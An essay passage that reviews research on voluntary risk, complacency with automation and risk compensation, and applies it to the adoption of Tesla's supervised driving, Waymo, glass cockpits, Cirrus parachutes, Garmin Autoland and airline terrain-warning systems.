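People may also tolerate more danger when they've chosen it. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more. He assumed that trial, error and correction had led society to an acceptable balance between the benefits and harms of technology. If so, accident records show how much risk people are willing to accept.

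For each activity, he estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, by what people spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by how much they contributed to people's income. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew a line through each group. At the same level of benefit, the risk on the voluntary line was about 1,000 times higher, and he concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks greater than involuntary ones by roughly that factor.

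The evidence for this famous figure is weak. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reexamined the same data and found that the involuntary line was based on four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards, so that point could have gone anywhere along the benefit axis. Two of the others, driving and flying, are activities that most people would call voluntary.

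Starr thought that acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit for both voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to his points, leaving out natural hazards, and found that risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. In their fit, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk falls by a factor of almost 20 each time the benefit doubles, and the curves eventually cross.

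The benefit estimates were just as fragile. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally simple method, based on the industry's output, gave about $100 at most. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap he was trying to measure.

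A more basic objection is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable or knowing how large it is. Accident records show the actual risk, not what people believed about it at the time. When psychologists in the 1970s asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies, the respondents generally thought that current risks were too high. They would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, but this described the levels they wanted, not the current ones. Paul Slovic, who helped develop this kind of survey, later argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that being voluntary was only one of several things that made a risk tolerable, along with familiarity, a sense of control and a low potential for catastrophe.

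Starr's comparison also has a selection problem. Skiers tolerate the risks of skiing partly because people who would hate those risks don't ski, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing a risk makes a person more tolerant of it. Horswill and McKenna (1999) came closer to isolating that effect in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*. They showed people videos of driving and told some to imagine being the driver and others a passenger. Those who imagined driving preferred higher speeds, although a crash at a given speed would be equally bad in either seat.

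Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the ability to avoid a risk played an important part in accepting it. The figure of 1,000 should be discarded, but people probably do accept greater risks when they choose them. This is a problem for the exposure argument. Like the skier, the person who switches on a risky machine and could be hurt by it chose the risk, feels in control of it and can stop. A bystander without that choice or control would probably demand a much safer machine, but has no say in whether to adopt it.

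### Whether the caution lasts

Even someone who starts out careful may relax later, and some relaxation is reasonable. Suppose checking a machine's work takes 25 cents' worth of time, and an error that slips through costs the user $1,000. If the machine makes an error once in 1,000 tasks, each check saves $1 on average, so the user should keep checking. If it makes an error once in 10,000 tasks, each check saves only 10 cents, so the user should stop. Exposure still gives the user more reason to check, since a user who bore only a tenth of the $1,000 loss should stop even at the higher error rate.

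Complacency is the decline in checking that follows a long run of use without failure. It becomes dangerous when checking falls below what the stakes justify, and laboratory experiments suggest that this can happen within an hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and fixed most of the faults. The participants also had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low.

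People caught nearly every fault when monitoring was their only task, so they weren't simply bad at reading gauges. They missed faults when they also had other work to do, and freeing people for other work is usually the reason for automating a task. They stayed alert when the machine was visibly unreliable, so people may supervise a machine better if it fails often enough to annoy them than if it rarely fails.

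Automation can also lead people to ignore evidence in front of them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. They were told that the aid was imperfect but the gauges were completely reliable. When the aid failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, participants with the aid followed it about two thirds of the time.

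The participants in these experiments had little at stake, so people who could die might do better. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up by the same three psychologists, offers some support for this. Participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, so a mild social stake helped. But *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably remove it. People only partly control their attention, and wanting to stay alert for hours isn't enough to keep them alert. Road data is needed to show how drivers behave when their lives are at stake over months instead of an hour.

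### Using up the safety

Complacent users watch the machine less. Users can also respond to a safer machine by using it in more dangerous ways, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, can drive faster and still stop in the same distance as before. *Safety at Any Price?*, by the economist Walter Oi (1977), states the underlying principle that people can reach whatever level of perceived injury risk they like by choosing among activities and goods. *Paradoxes of the Safe Society* uses similar reasoning to explain why people who say they loathe risk take more risks as society becomes safer.

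The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety devices recently required by law. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number that earlier trends predicted and concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset virtually all of the gain. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, but his comparison between states didn't show this shift.

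Later research gives much less support to the claim that careless driving completely offsets the benefit of safety devices. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that greater seat belt use clearly reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. But drivers rarely notice a seat belt while driving, while they can feel the difference better brakes make, so compensation should be strongest where a device changes how the car handles.

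A Munich taxi company provided an unusually good test of this because part of its fleet had anti-lock brakes and the rest was otherwise the same. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that over about three years the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others. Observers posing as passengers, who didn't know which brakes a taxi had, also recorded sharper turns and poorer lane-keeping in the taxis with anti-lock brakes.

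Gerald Wilde, a psychologist and prominent advocate of risk compensation, reports in *Target Risk* that the company then began charging drivers for part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records, after which accidents fell considerably. The drivers had already been risking injury or death, but the repair charges seem to have made them more careful. One company's before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, and the threat of dismissal may explain most of the drop. But minor damage is much more common than a fatal crash, so drivers could expect to pay for repairs at some point. Exposure to small, frequent losses may therefore make people more careful than exposure to an unlikely catastrophe.

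Risk compensation can also reduce the share of harm that falls on the user. If a device halves a driver's risk and the driver responds by going faster, the driver's risk may be no higher than before while pedestrians are in more danger.

### Trusting oneself to catch the error

Many people who accept these findings would still think of themselves as exceptions. In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (Svenson, 1981), students compared themselves with the other drivers in the study, and 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half. *It won't happen to me* (McKenna, 1993) found that people thought they were less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. They seemed to be overrating their own control, since general optimism would have made them feel safer than average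 as passengers too.

Someone who believes that they drive better than almost everyone will want a self-driving car to be far safer than the average driver before letting it drive, which can slow adoption. People can also judge a machine's mistakes harshly. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on the model or a human. Those who had seen the model make errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

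*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People's confidence in their own skill therefore makes them resist products that replace them, but supervising a product reinforces that confidence. Partial driving automation and AI agents that ask for approval before acting both give the user this supervisory role.

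The effect on the decision to adopt can be large. Suppose a user expects to catch 90% of a machine's failures but catches only a third, the rate people achieved in the simulated flight task when the system's reliability stayed constant. The user expects to miss one failure in ten but misses two in three, and so underestimates their expected harm by a factor of almost seven. In the threshold rule, this has the same effect as shifting 85% of the harm onto other people, even though the user still bears all of it.

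## Have drivers adopted driver assistance cautiously?

If fear for one's own life slows the adoption of risky automation, the effect should appear among drivers, who risk their own lives when they switch on driver assistance. The most relevant systems are Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). They steer and control the car's speed at the same time, while the driver watches. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can change lanes, stop at traffic lights and make turns on city streets as well as highways. Despite its name, the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system makes a mistake. Tesla's older and more limited Autopilot, which Walter Huang was using when he died, mainly kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front.

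Waymo, a driverless service owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has nobody at the wheel to supervise the car, and passengers can't take over if something goes wrong.

### Who gets hurt

In a supervised car, the driver decides whether to buy the system and whether to switch it on for each trip. A failure can kill the driver, passengers, people in other cars, cyclists or pedestrians. Hitting a crash barrier at highway speed, as Huang's car did, mainly hurts the people inside, while a car that hits a pedestrian in town usually hurts only the pedestrian. The driver's exposure share is therefore probably high on highways and much lower on city streets, where drivers now use FSD a lot. Tesla analysed nearly 2 billion FSD miles from 2025 in *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, and over 700 million of them were off the highway.

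A driverless taxi company decides to put the car on the road, and the passenger decides to get in. The passenger risks injury during one ride, while the company risks lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the loss of its licence. Other road users have no say in either decision.

In July 2026, about 40 Tesla taxis were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s self-driving software is selling faster than ever*, while nearly 1.5 million customers' cars had supervised FSD. Tesla seems far more cautious when it can't rely on a customer to catch the software's errors and take responsibility for them. But this is a poor test of whether exposure causes that caution, because removing the driver also makes the software more dangerous, and some states require a permit for driverless cars.

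### How quickly drivers signed up

Tesla kept the number of FSD users to itself until it published its results for the end of 2025. Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time* attributes the change to Elon Musk's pay package, which uses the number as one of its targets. The figures since then show use growing faster and faster:

| End of | Active FSD users | Cars delivered to date | Users per 100 cars delivered |
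|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.80 million | 7.3 million | 11 |
| December 2025 | 1.10 million | 8.9 million | 12 |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million | 9.7 million | 15 |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | 10.2 million | 17 |

The June figures come from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The September user count comes from 刘 (2026), *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, a Chinese newspaper report on Tesla's third-quarter results. Over 55% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America in the second quarter of 2026 included FSD, and over 75% did in the third quarter.

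Owners look hesitant based on the rate of 17 users per 100 cars, but eager based on the 75% rate among new buyers. The lower rate is misleading because the 10.2 million cars include scrapped cars and many in countries that haven't approved FSD, which was available in only 12 countries in June 2026. However, Tesla's count of users includes everyone who paid for FSD in advance, whether or not they still use it.

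Price explains much of the early hesitation. Tesla once charged as much as $15,000 for FSD, and later $8,000. In February 2026 it began ending one-time purchases, which are no longer available in most markets. FSD now costs $99 a month in the United States, so $8,000 would pay for almost seven years.

Electrek reports that 70% of FSD users at the end of 2025 had bought it outright, and Stumpf, in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers*, puts the share at 55% in June 2026. These shares imply that monthly subscribers rose from about 330,000 to 670,000, while outright owners rose from about 770,000 to 810,000. Monthly subscribers therefore accounted for almost nine tenths of the growth.

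Fear of crashing doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a new payment plan doesn't make a car any safer. Tesla was also improving the software and bringing a version of it to older cars, so price probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, many of the people who had held out against FSD seem to have been put off by a price of thousands of dollars.

A monthly subscription also makes it cheap for a careful buyer to try FSD and quit, although quitting can't undo a serious crash.

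The figure of 75% needs careful interpretation because Tesla no longer includes basic Autopilot in new cars. They now come only with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Buyers who want the car to stay in its lane on the highway, as a basic Toyota Camry does, must subscribe to a system that also drives through cities. Some of them may use it as they would have used Autopilot. Musk's pay target of 10 million subscriptions gives Tesla a strong reason to package its cars this way. Stumpf also notes that the earlier figure of 55% may include buyers on a 30-day free trial, although the total user count excludes trials.

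In Europe, regulators decided when adoption could start. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and by the end of September nine EU countries had approved it. By then, more than 100,000 people in those countries were using it and had driven over 160 million kilometres. These drivers could have waited a year or two to see how the first users got on.

About a quarter of new North American buyers still went without FSD in the third quarter. Some may well have thought it was dangerous, and others may not have wanted another monthly bill. Tesla's figures don't separate these reasons, but price, packaging and permits account for so much of the pattern that fear can explain little of it.

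### What drivers do once they have it

Much of the evidence on whether drivers keep watching the road comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems. They found that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, though none of the three systems could safely drive a car on its own.

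Ignorance of the danger is only part of the explanation. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), many of these drivers had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Like Huang, they kept using the system after seeing it fail.

Super Cruise users were over four times as likely as ProPILOT users to treat the car as self-driving (53% versus 12%). Exposure to harm can't explain this gap, because both groups would be hurt in a crash. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. Nissan's system required hands on the wheel and had "Assist" in its name. The owners differed too, so design and marketing may not explain the whole gap. Still,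 carmakers' choices may affect how carefully people supervise these systems more than the risk of being killed does.

The laboratory experiments on complacency did not show whether people would stay alert if their lives depended on it. Month-long studies on real roads suggest that many don't. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), researchers lent ten people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

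IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger study that followed 29 Volvo drivers in three groups for four weeks each. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, whose members did a lot of highway driving, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning, so its distraction had less room to increase.

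IIHS also reports on 14 people new to partial automation who spent a month with a Tesla Model 3. They drove about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so the total overstates how inattentive the drivers were.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated because the driver responded too slowly fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to nudge the wheel. Around the warnings, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, and they let go again sooner after a warning stopped.

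One of the 14 drivers in the study accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of the trip. A forecast based on the typical user's caution would miss this driver, who is the one other road users should worry about.

These studies are small, and the volunteers hadn't chosen to buy the cars. They also knew that researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Newer Teslas watch the driver with a camera, which is a stricter check than a sensor in the steering wheel.

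In *Article 39*, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes followed an attention warning within the previous seven seconds. This is evidence that drivers usually satisfied the monitoring system. Tesla also treats it as evidence that they were highly attentive, but drivers in the Model 3 study got better at satisfying the monitoring system while paying less attention.

### What drivers switch off

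Drivers also decide which safety features to leave on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) covers nearly 2,400 cars checked at dealerships around Washington, D.C. Front crash prevention, which warns of a collision or brakes automatically, was on in 96% of the cars that had it, although in many newer models drivers can't turn it off. Systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, or steer them back, were on in 87%, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier.

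Better design probably explains more of the increase than greater fear of crashing does. Many drivers had switched the older systems off because the beeping annoyed them. IIHS's *lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* mentions an earlier check of Honda cars in which only a third had lane departure warning on. Newer cars more often vibrate the seat or steering wheel instead of beeping. Carmakers have also moved many of the off switches from buttons to settings menus, where they are harder to find.

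Speed warnings show the same pattern. Drivers left them on in 71% of cars where they were only visual, but in 14% of cars where they made a sound. Speeding is a factor in more than a quarter of American road deaths, so drivers who turn the warning off give up some protection for themselves and everyone nearby. They may dislike the noise or want to speed, and in either case avoiding a small daily irritation can matter more to them than reducing a small chance of dying.

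Drivers still seem quite willing to accept supervision that protects them from their own inattention, as long as it doesn't bother them much. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, a survey of nearly 3,500 people whose cars monitor their attention, 87% said they kept the system on for most or all of their trips. The few who had turned it off complained about annoying and frequent alerts. Most of the Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT users also told IIHS that attention reminders made them feel safer.

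Drivers also know that inattention is a problem. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that respondents ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical faults. Many drivers who agree are presumably thinking of other people, since most rate their own skill highly.

### What happened after crashes

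In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that added more prominent warnings, so owners could keep using Autopilot. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

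NHTSA then opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, after dozens of reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

The number of FSD users rose in every quarter after that. It went from 1.04 million just before the second investigation to 1.74 million a year later. This total would be slow to fall even if owners became worried, because it still counts people who bought FSD outright and then stopped using it. Monthly subscribers can cancel, so their number should fall first, but it roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. Tesla was changing its pricing at the time, and some worried subscribers may have left while more joined, but there's no sign of a general retreat from FSD.

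Tesla's published counts go back only to the end of 2024, so there's no public record to check for earlier crashes, including Huang's. But the survey in which 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving came after several widely reported deaths. IIHS researcher Ian Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every investigation of a fatal partial-automation crash that his team had seen. Drivers could have protected themselves from that danger by watching the road, without giving up the system or waiting for Tesla to fix anything.

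A few fatal crashes among hundreds of thousands of users imply a small risk to each, so someone who finds the system useful may reasonably keep using it. But this record gives the strong form of the claim little support, because the clearest fix came from a regulator and targeted drivers' own lack of caution.

A regulator also intervened in the best-known case involving a driverless service. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. The pedestrian had not chosen to use Cruise, and passengers were still riding in its cars when the state acted.

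### Fear of driverless cars

People say they are much more afraid of cars with no driver. In a February 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It was Waymo's busiest month there so far.

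The ridership figures are compatible with what people tell AAA. California has about 27 million licensed drivers. If 13% of them trust self-driving cars, those 3.5 million people could account for every ride in September by taking one about every ten weeks. If only half of them live where Waymo operates, they would need to take one about every five weeks. Waymo could therefore grow a good deal without attracting riders who are afraid of self-driving cars.

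Waymo's growth is also a poor measure of how fast the public would adopt driverless cars, because many people who want to use them can't yet. Waymo had only about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that it wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo also has to prepare new areas and, in some states, get permits. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands of people had signed up before the service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and that Waymo let them in gradually.

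Weak demand may also be limiting Waymo's ridership. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer before the September record, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Some empty miles are unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer, but they could also mean that Waymo is adding cars faster than riders in some places, whether because of fear, fares or waiting times.

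People who do ride in driverless cars have good evidence for their choice. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial incidents involving automated cars, while many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. By this measure, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

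Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The study depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, and most of those crashes were far from fatal. Even so, it would take a large error in that judgement to make Waymo look more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

The majority who fear self-driving cars may be avoiding a ride that is safer than driving themselves, while many Tesla buyers have accepted a system with much weaker evidence of safety. Tesla buyers are a self-selected group, so this doesn't show that the same people fear one and trust the other. But it is what you would expect if people find a steering wheel in front of them more reassuring than a low crash rate.

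### Whether supervised driving is safer

If partial automation prevents crashes, drivers who adopted it quickly were looking after themselves, even if they adopted it for convenience.

Independent evidence so far doesn't show a safety benefit from Level 2 automation. IIHS (2024) describes studies of insurance claims and police-reported crashes for BMW and Nissan cars. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings clearly helped. In Nissan Rogues with both features, front-to-rear crashes were 49% less common than in Rogues with neither. But the claims data showed no further benefit from adding Level 2 automation.

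Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues without these features, but better headlights may account for much of the difference. Jessica Cicchino, who ran the analysis, found that the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT Assist, and that it was largest in the dark. The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights.

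The BMWs showed no significant change in lane departure crashes. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like heated seats, rather than a safety technology. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because researchers couldn't tell whether the systems were on when the cars crashed. The cars were also between 5 and 11 years old, and newer systems could be much better.

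Tesla reports in *Article 39* that, depending on the type of road, major collisions are 40% to 69% less common per mile with FSD than in Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes some of the differences that made the Nissan figures misleading. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If people take over when it rains or when a junction looks difficult, manual driving will have more collisions per mile even if FSD doesn't prevent any. The Nissan case shows that an apparent benefit of this size can have another cause.

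Tesla's figures also measure the software together with the driver supervising it. They could be accurate today but become too optimistic later if drivers watch less closely as the software improves. They could also become too pessimistic, since drivers have to intervene less often when the software is better.

Fast adoption of FSD may therefore turn out to have been safe, but most of the people who signed up couldn't have known that. The same was true of the earlier systems. By 2023, more than half of new models on sale in the United States offered partial automation, but IIHS didn't publish its crash study of the BMWs and Nissans, some of them from the 2013 model year, until July 2024. If the study had found that the automation was causing crashes, drivers would have learned this a decade after the first of those cars went on sale.

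## Have pilots and airlines automated cautiously?

Private owners who fly their own light aircraft choose the equipment and may die if it fails. Airline managers choose equipment for crews and passengers, and are usually not aboard themselves. If personal exposure makes people cautious, private owners should adopt unproven automation more slowly than airlines. The comparison is imperfect, though, because regulators hold airlines to much stricter standards and much of the new equipment reached airliners first.

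### Private owners and the glass cockpit

A glass cockpit replaces dials with computer screens that combine the flight instruments, navigation and autopilot. In 2000, dials were still standard in new single-engine aircraft, according to AVweb's *NTSB To Review Glass Cockpit Safety In Online Meeting*. Cirrus, Diamond and Cessna introduced glass cockpits between July and October 2003 (Hennig, 2012). The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-10-36 through -41* (2010) reports that by 2006, 92% of the 2,540 new piston aircraft delivered had a glass cockpit.

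That is very fast, but manufacturers made much of the decision. Cirrus moved its whole range to screens at once, so buyers could no longer get a new Cirrus with dials. Hesitant owners could still keep an old aircraft or buy a used one, and the 92% figure doesn't count them.

The NTSB published its study of whether the screens made flying safer in March 2010, four years after nearly all buyers of new aircraft had them. It compared single-engine aircraft of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006, with and without the screens, which removed most differences in age and airframe. The accident rates below cover 2006 and 2007 and come from Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*.

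| | Glass | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the study | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The fatal accident rates imply that an owner who flies 100 hours a year has roughly a 1 in 970 chance of a fatal accident each year with a glass cockpit and a 1 in 2,300 chance without one.

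Those odds can't be read as the effect of the screens. The fatal rates are based on few accidents, and the flight hours come from a survey that only 33% of glass users and 25% of conventional users answered. As Plane & Pilot points out, the two groups also flew differently. Glass aircraft made longer trips, spent more time on instrument flight plans and did less teaching, and student pilots flying circuits seldom have fatal accidents. The magazine instead compares glass aircraft with all private aircraft on personal and business trips, which gives fatal rates of 1.65 for glass aircraft and 1.89 for all private aircraft. But the second figure includes aircraft that are decades old, so these groups aren't well matched either.

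Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* describes how the NTSB split its figures by type of flight. Fatal accident rates were equally low with and without glass cockpits during lessons, but higher with glass on personal and business trips. They were also higher with glass in both good and bad weather. The pilots in the glass accidents had more hours and better qualifications. Differences in instruction and weather therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, although there were so few fatal accidents that each group is very small.

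A later study of 20,000 aircraft delivered between 1996 and 2010 found no safety benefit either, and found more accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings, according to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*. The screens may not have made flying more dangerous, but they didn't bring the improvement buyers could reasonably have expected.

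The manufacturers' association, quoted in Aviation Safety, objected that the NTSB had ignored how the new equipment itself encouraged more long flights. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the case that adopters were cautious. If owners with better screens set off on trips they would once have cancelled, they were engaging in risk compensation with their own lives at stake, and some of the deaths on those trips are a consequence of adoption even if every screen worked perfectly.

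Some faults were also new. In a conventional cockpit, a blocked pitot tube (the probe that senses airspeed) disables one dial. When one was blocked in a 2007 accident in New Mexico, the pilot lost the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb readings together, and the display showed only a message that a computer had failed. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, didn't require training on specific systems. Apart from the course that came with a new aircraft, owners had to find such training for themselves. Although pilots were risking their lives, the requirement to train often came from insurers, who stood to lose money and made it a condition of cover. Their requirements varied widely.

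### A parachute that pilots didn't pull

Since 1998, Cirrus has built its aircraft with a rocket-fired parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground. The pilot only has to pull a red handle in the ceiling. By the end of 2024, the parachute had saved 269 people in 132 deployments, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots.

The parachute doesn't take control away from the pilot in normal flight, and the person who decides whether to use it is the one it would save. Even so, Cirrus aircraft once had nearly twice the industry's average accident rate, according to AOPA's *Pull early, pull often*. The rate later fell to less than half the average. The planes had parachutes throughout, so the parachute alone can't explain the improvement.

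Instructors, helped by an owners' group, began teaching pilots to treat the parachute as a first response in an emergency instead of a last resort. AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* mainly credits this change in training for a record low fatal accident rate of 0.32 per 100,000 hours. According to Air Facts Journal's *Cirrus fatal crash vs CAPS events*, 2014 was the first year in which parachute deployments (12) outnumbered fatal accidents (3).

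Pilots may hesitate to pull the parachute handle because using it can write off the aircraft, while a pilot who believes they can still land safely expects to lose nothing by trying. The early scepticism that AVweb's *Did The Parachute Beget Cirrus Hate?* describes probably added to their reluctance. A pilot who overrates their own skill will wait too long, and below a certain height the parachute no longer works.

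Smithsonian Magazine reports on an analysis of 288 Cirrus accidents, including 57 parachute deployments, that found 13-fold lower odds of a death when the pilot used the parachute. Some pilots who didn't use it were already too low or too fast for it to work, which exaggerates the benefit. Others had minor runway accidents where no one needed a parachute, which understates it. But a device with an effect anywhere near that large should have been popular from the start with the people it protects.

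### A button that lands the aircraft

Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, goes much further. Anyone on board can press a button, and the system picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts.

The FAA first certified emergency autoland in 2020. By June 2026 more than 2,000 aircraft had it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), and it was close to standard on turbine aircraft that owners fly themselves. Those owners have good reason to adopt it quickly, because they often fly with family and without a second pilot, so if they had a heart attack, everyone on board could die. Personal exposure seems to have sped up adoption here, although manufacturers again made the system standard on several models, and its cost is easy to overlook in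 the price of the aircraft, which was several million dollars until piston models got the system in 2025.

For five years, owners bought Garmin Autoland with only tests as evidence that it worked. Its first real emergency came in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. Neither of the two pilots was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). They had put on oxygen masks and could have taken over, but with ice, cloud and mountains around them, they left the system in control.

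Most of the danger from a wrong decision by Autoland falls on the people on board, but some falls on other aircraft. The British regulator, the UK CAA, warns that Autoland may choose a runway that other aircraft aren't using, or a closed one if its software is older, and that it can cause another aircraft's collision-avoidance system to reverse its instructions. The pilots of those other aircraft had no part in the decision to buy Autoland. For an owner who has passed out while flying, the alternative is an almost certain crash, so even fairly unreliable automation would be worth having.

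### What airlines installed before they had to

Airline pilots often flew undamaged aircraft into hillsides they couldn't see. In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman began work on a ground-proximity warning system, which used the aircraft's radio altimeter to detect terrain and alert the crew. Only a few airlines had installed it voluntarily by the start of the 1970s, according to AOPA.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit high ground about 25 miles short of the airport, killing all 92 people on board (FAA, *Boeing 727-231*). The FAA's rule requiring a ground proximity warning system on large jets is dated 18 December 1974, 17 days after the crash (FAA, 1998). Airlines had until 1 December 1975 to comply, with extensions of up to six months for those that could show good cause (FAA, rule text). Most airlines had declined to install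 the system when it was optional, but they installed it within about a year of the rule.

The system's successor, enhanced ground-proximity warning, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. Airlines adopted it much more willingly. American, Alaska, Delta and United had done so before the FAA proposed a rule, according to Lopez, and the major US airlines' association had agreed to install it across its members' fleets. But an earlier report by Lopez says the programme anticipated an FAA move to make the systems compulsory. By the time the final rule came in March 2000, Honeywell had orders for almost 11,000 systems from airlines and other operators, FlightGlobal reports.

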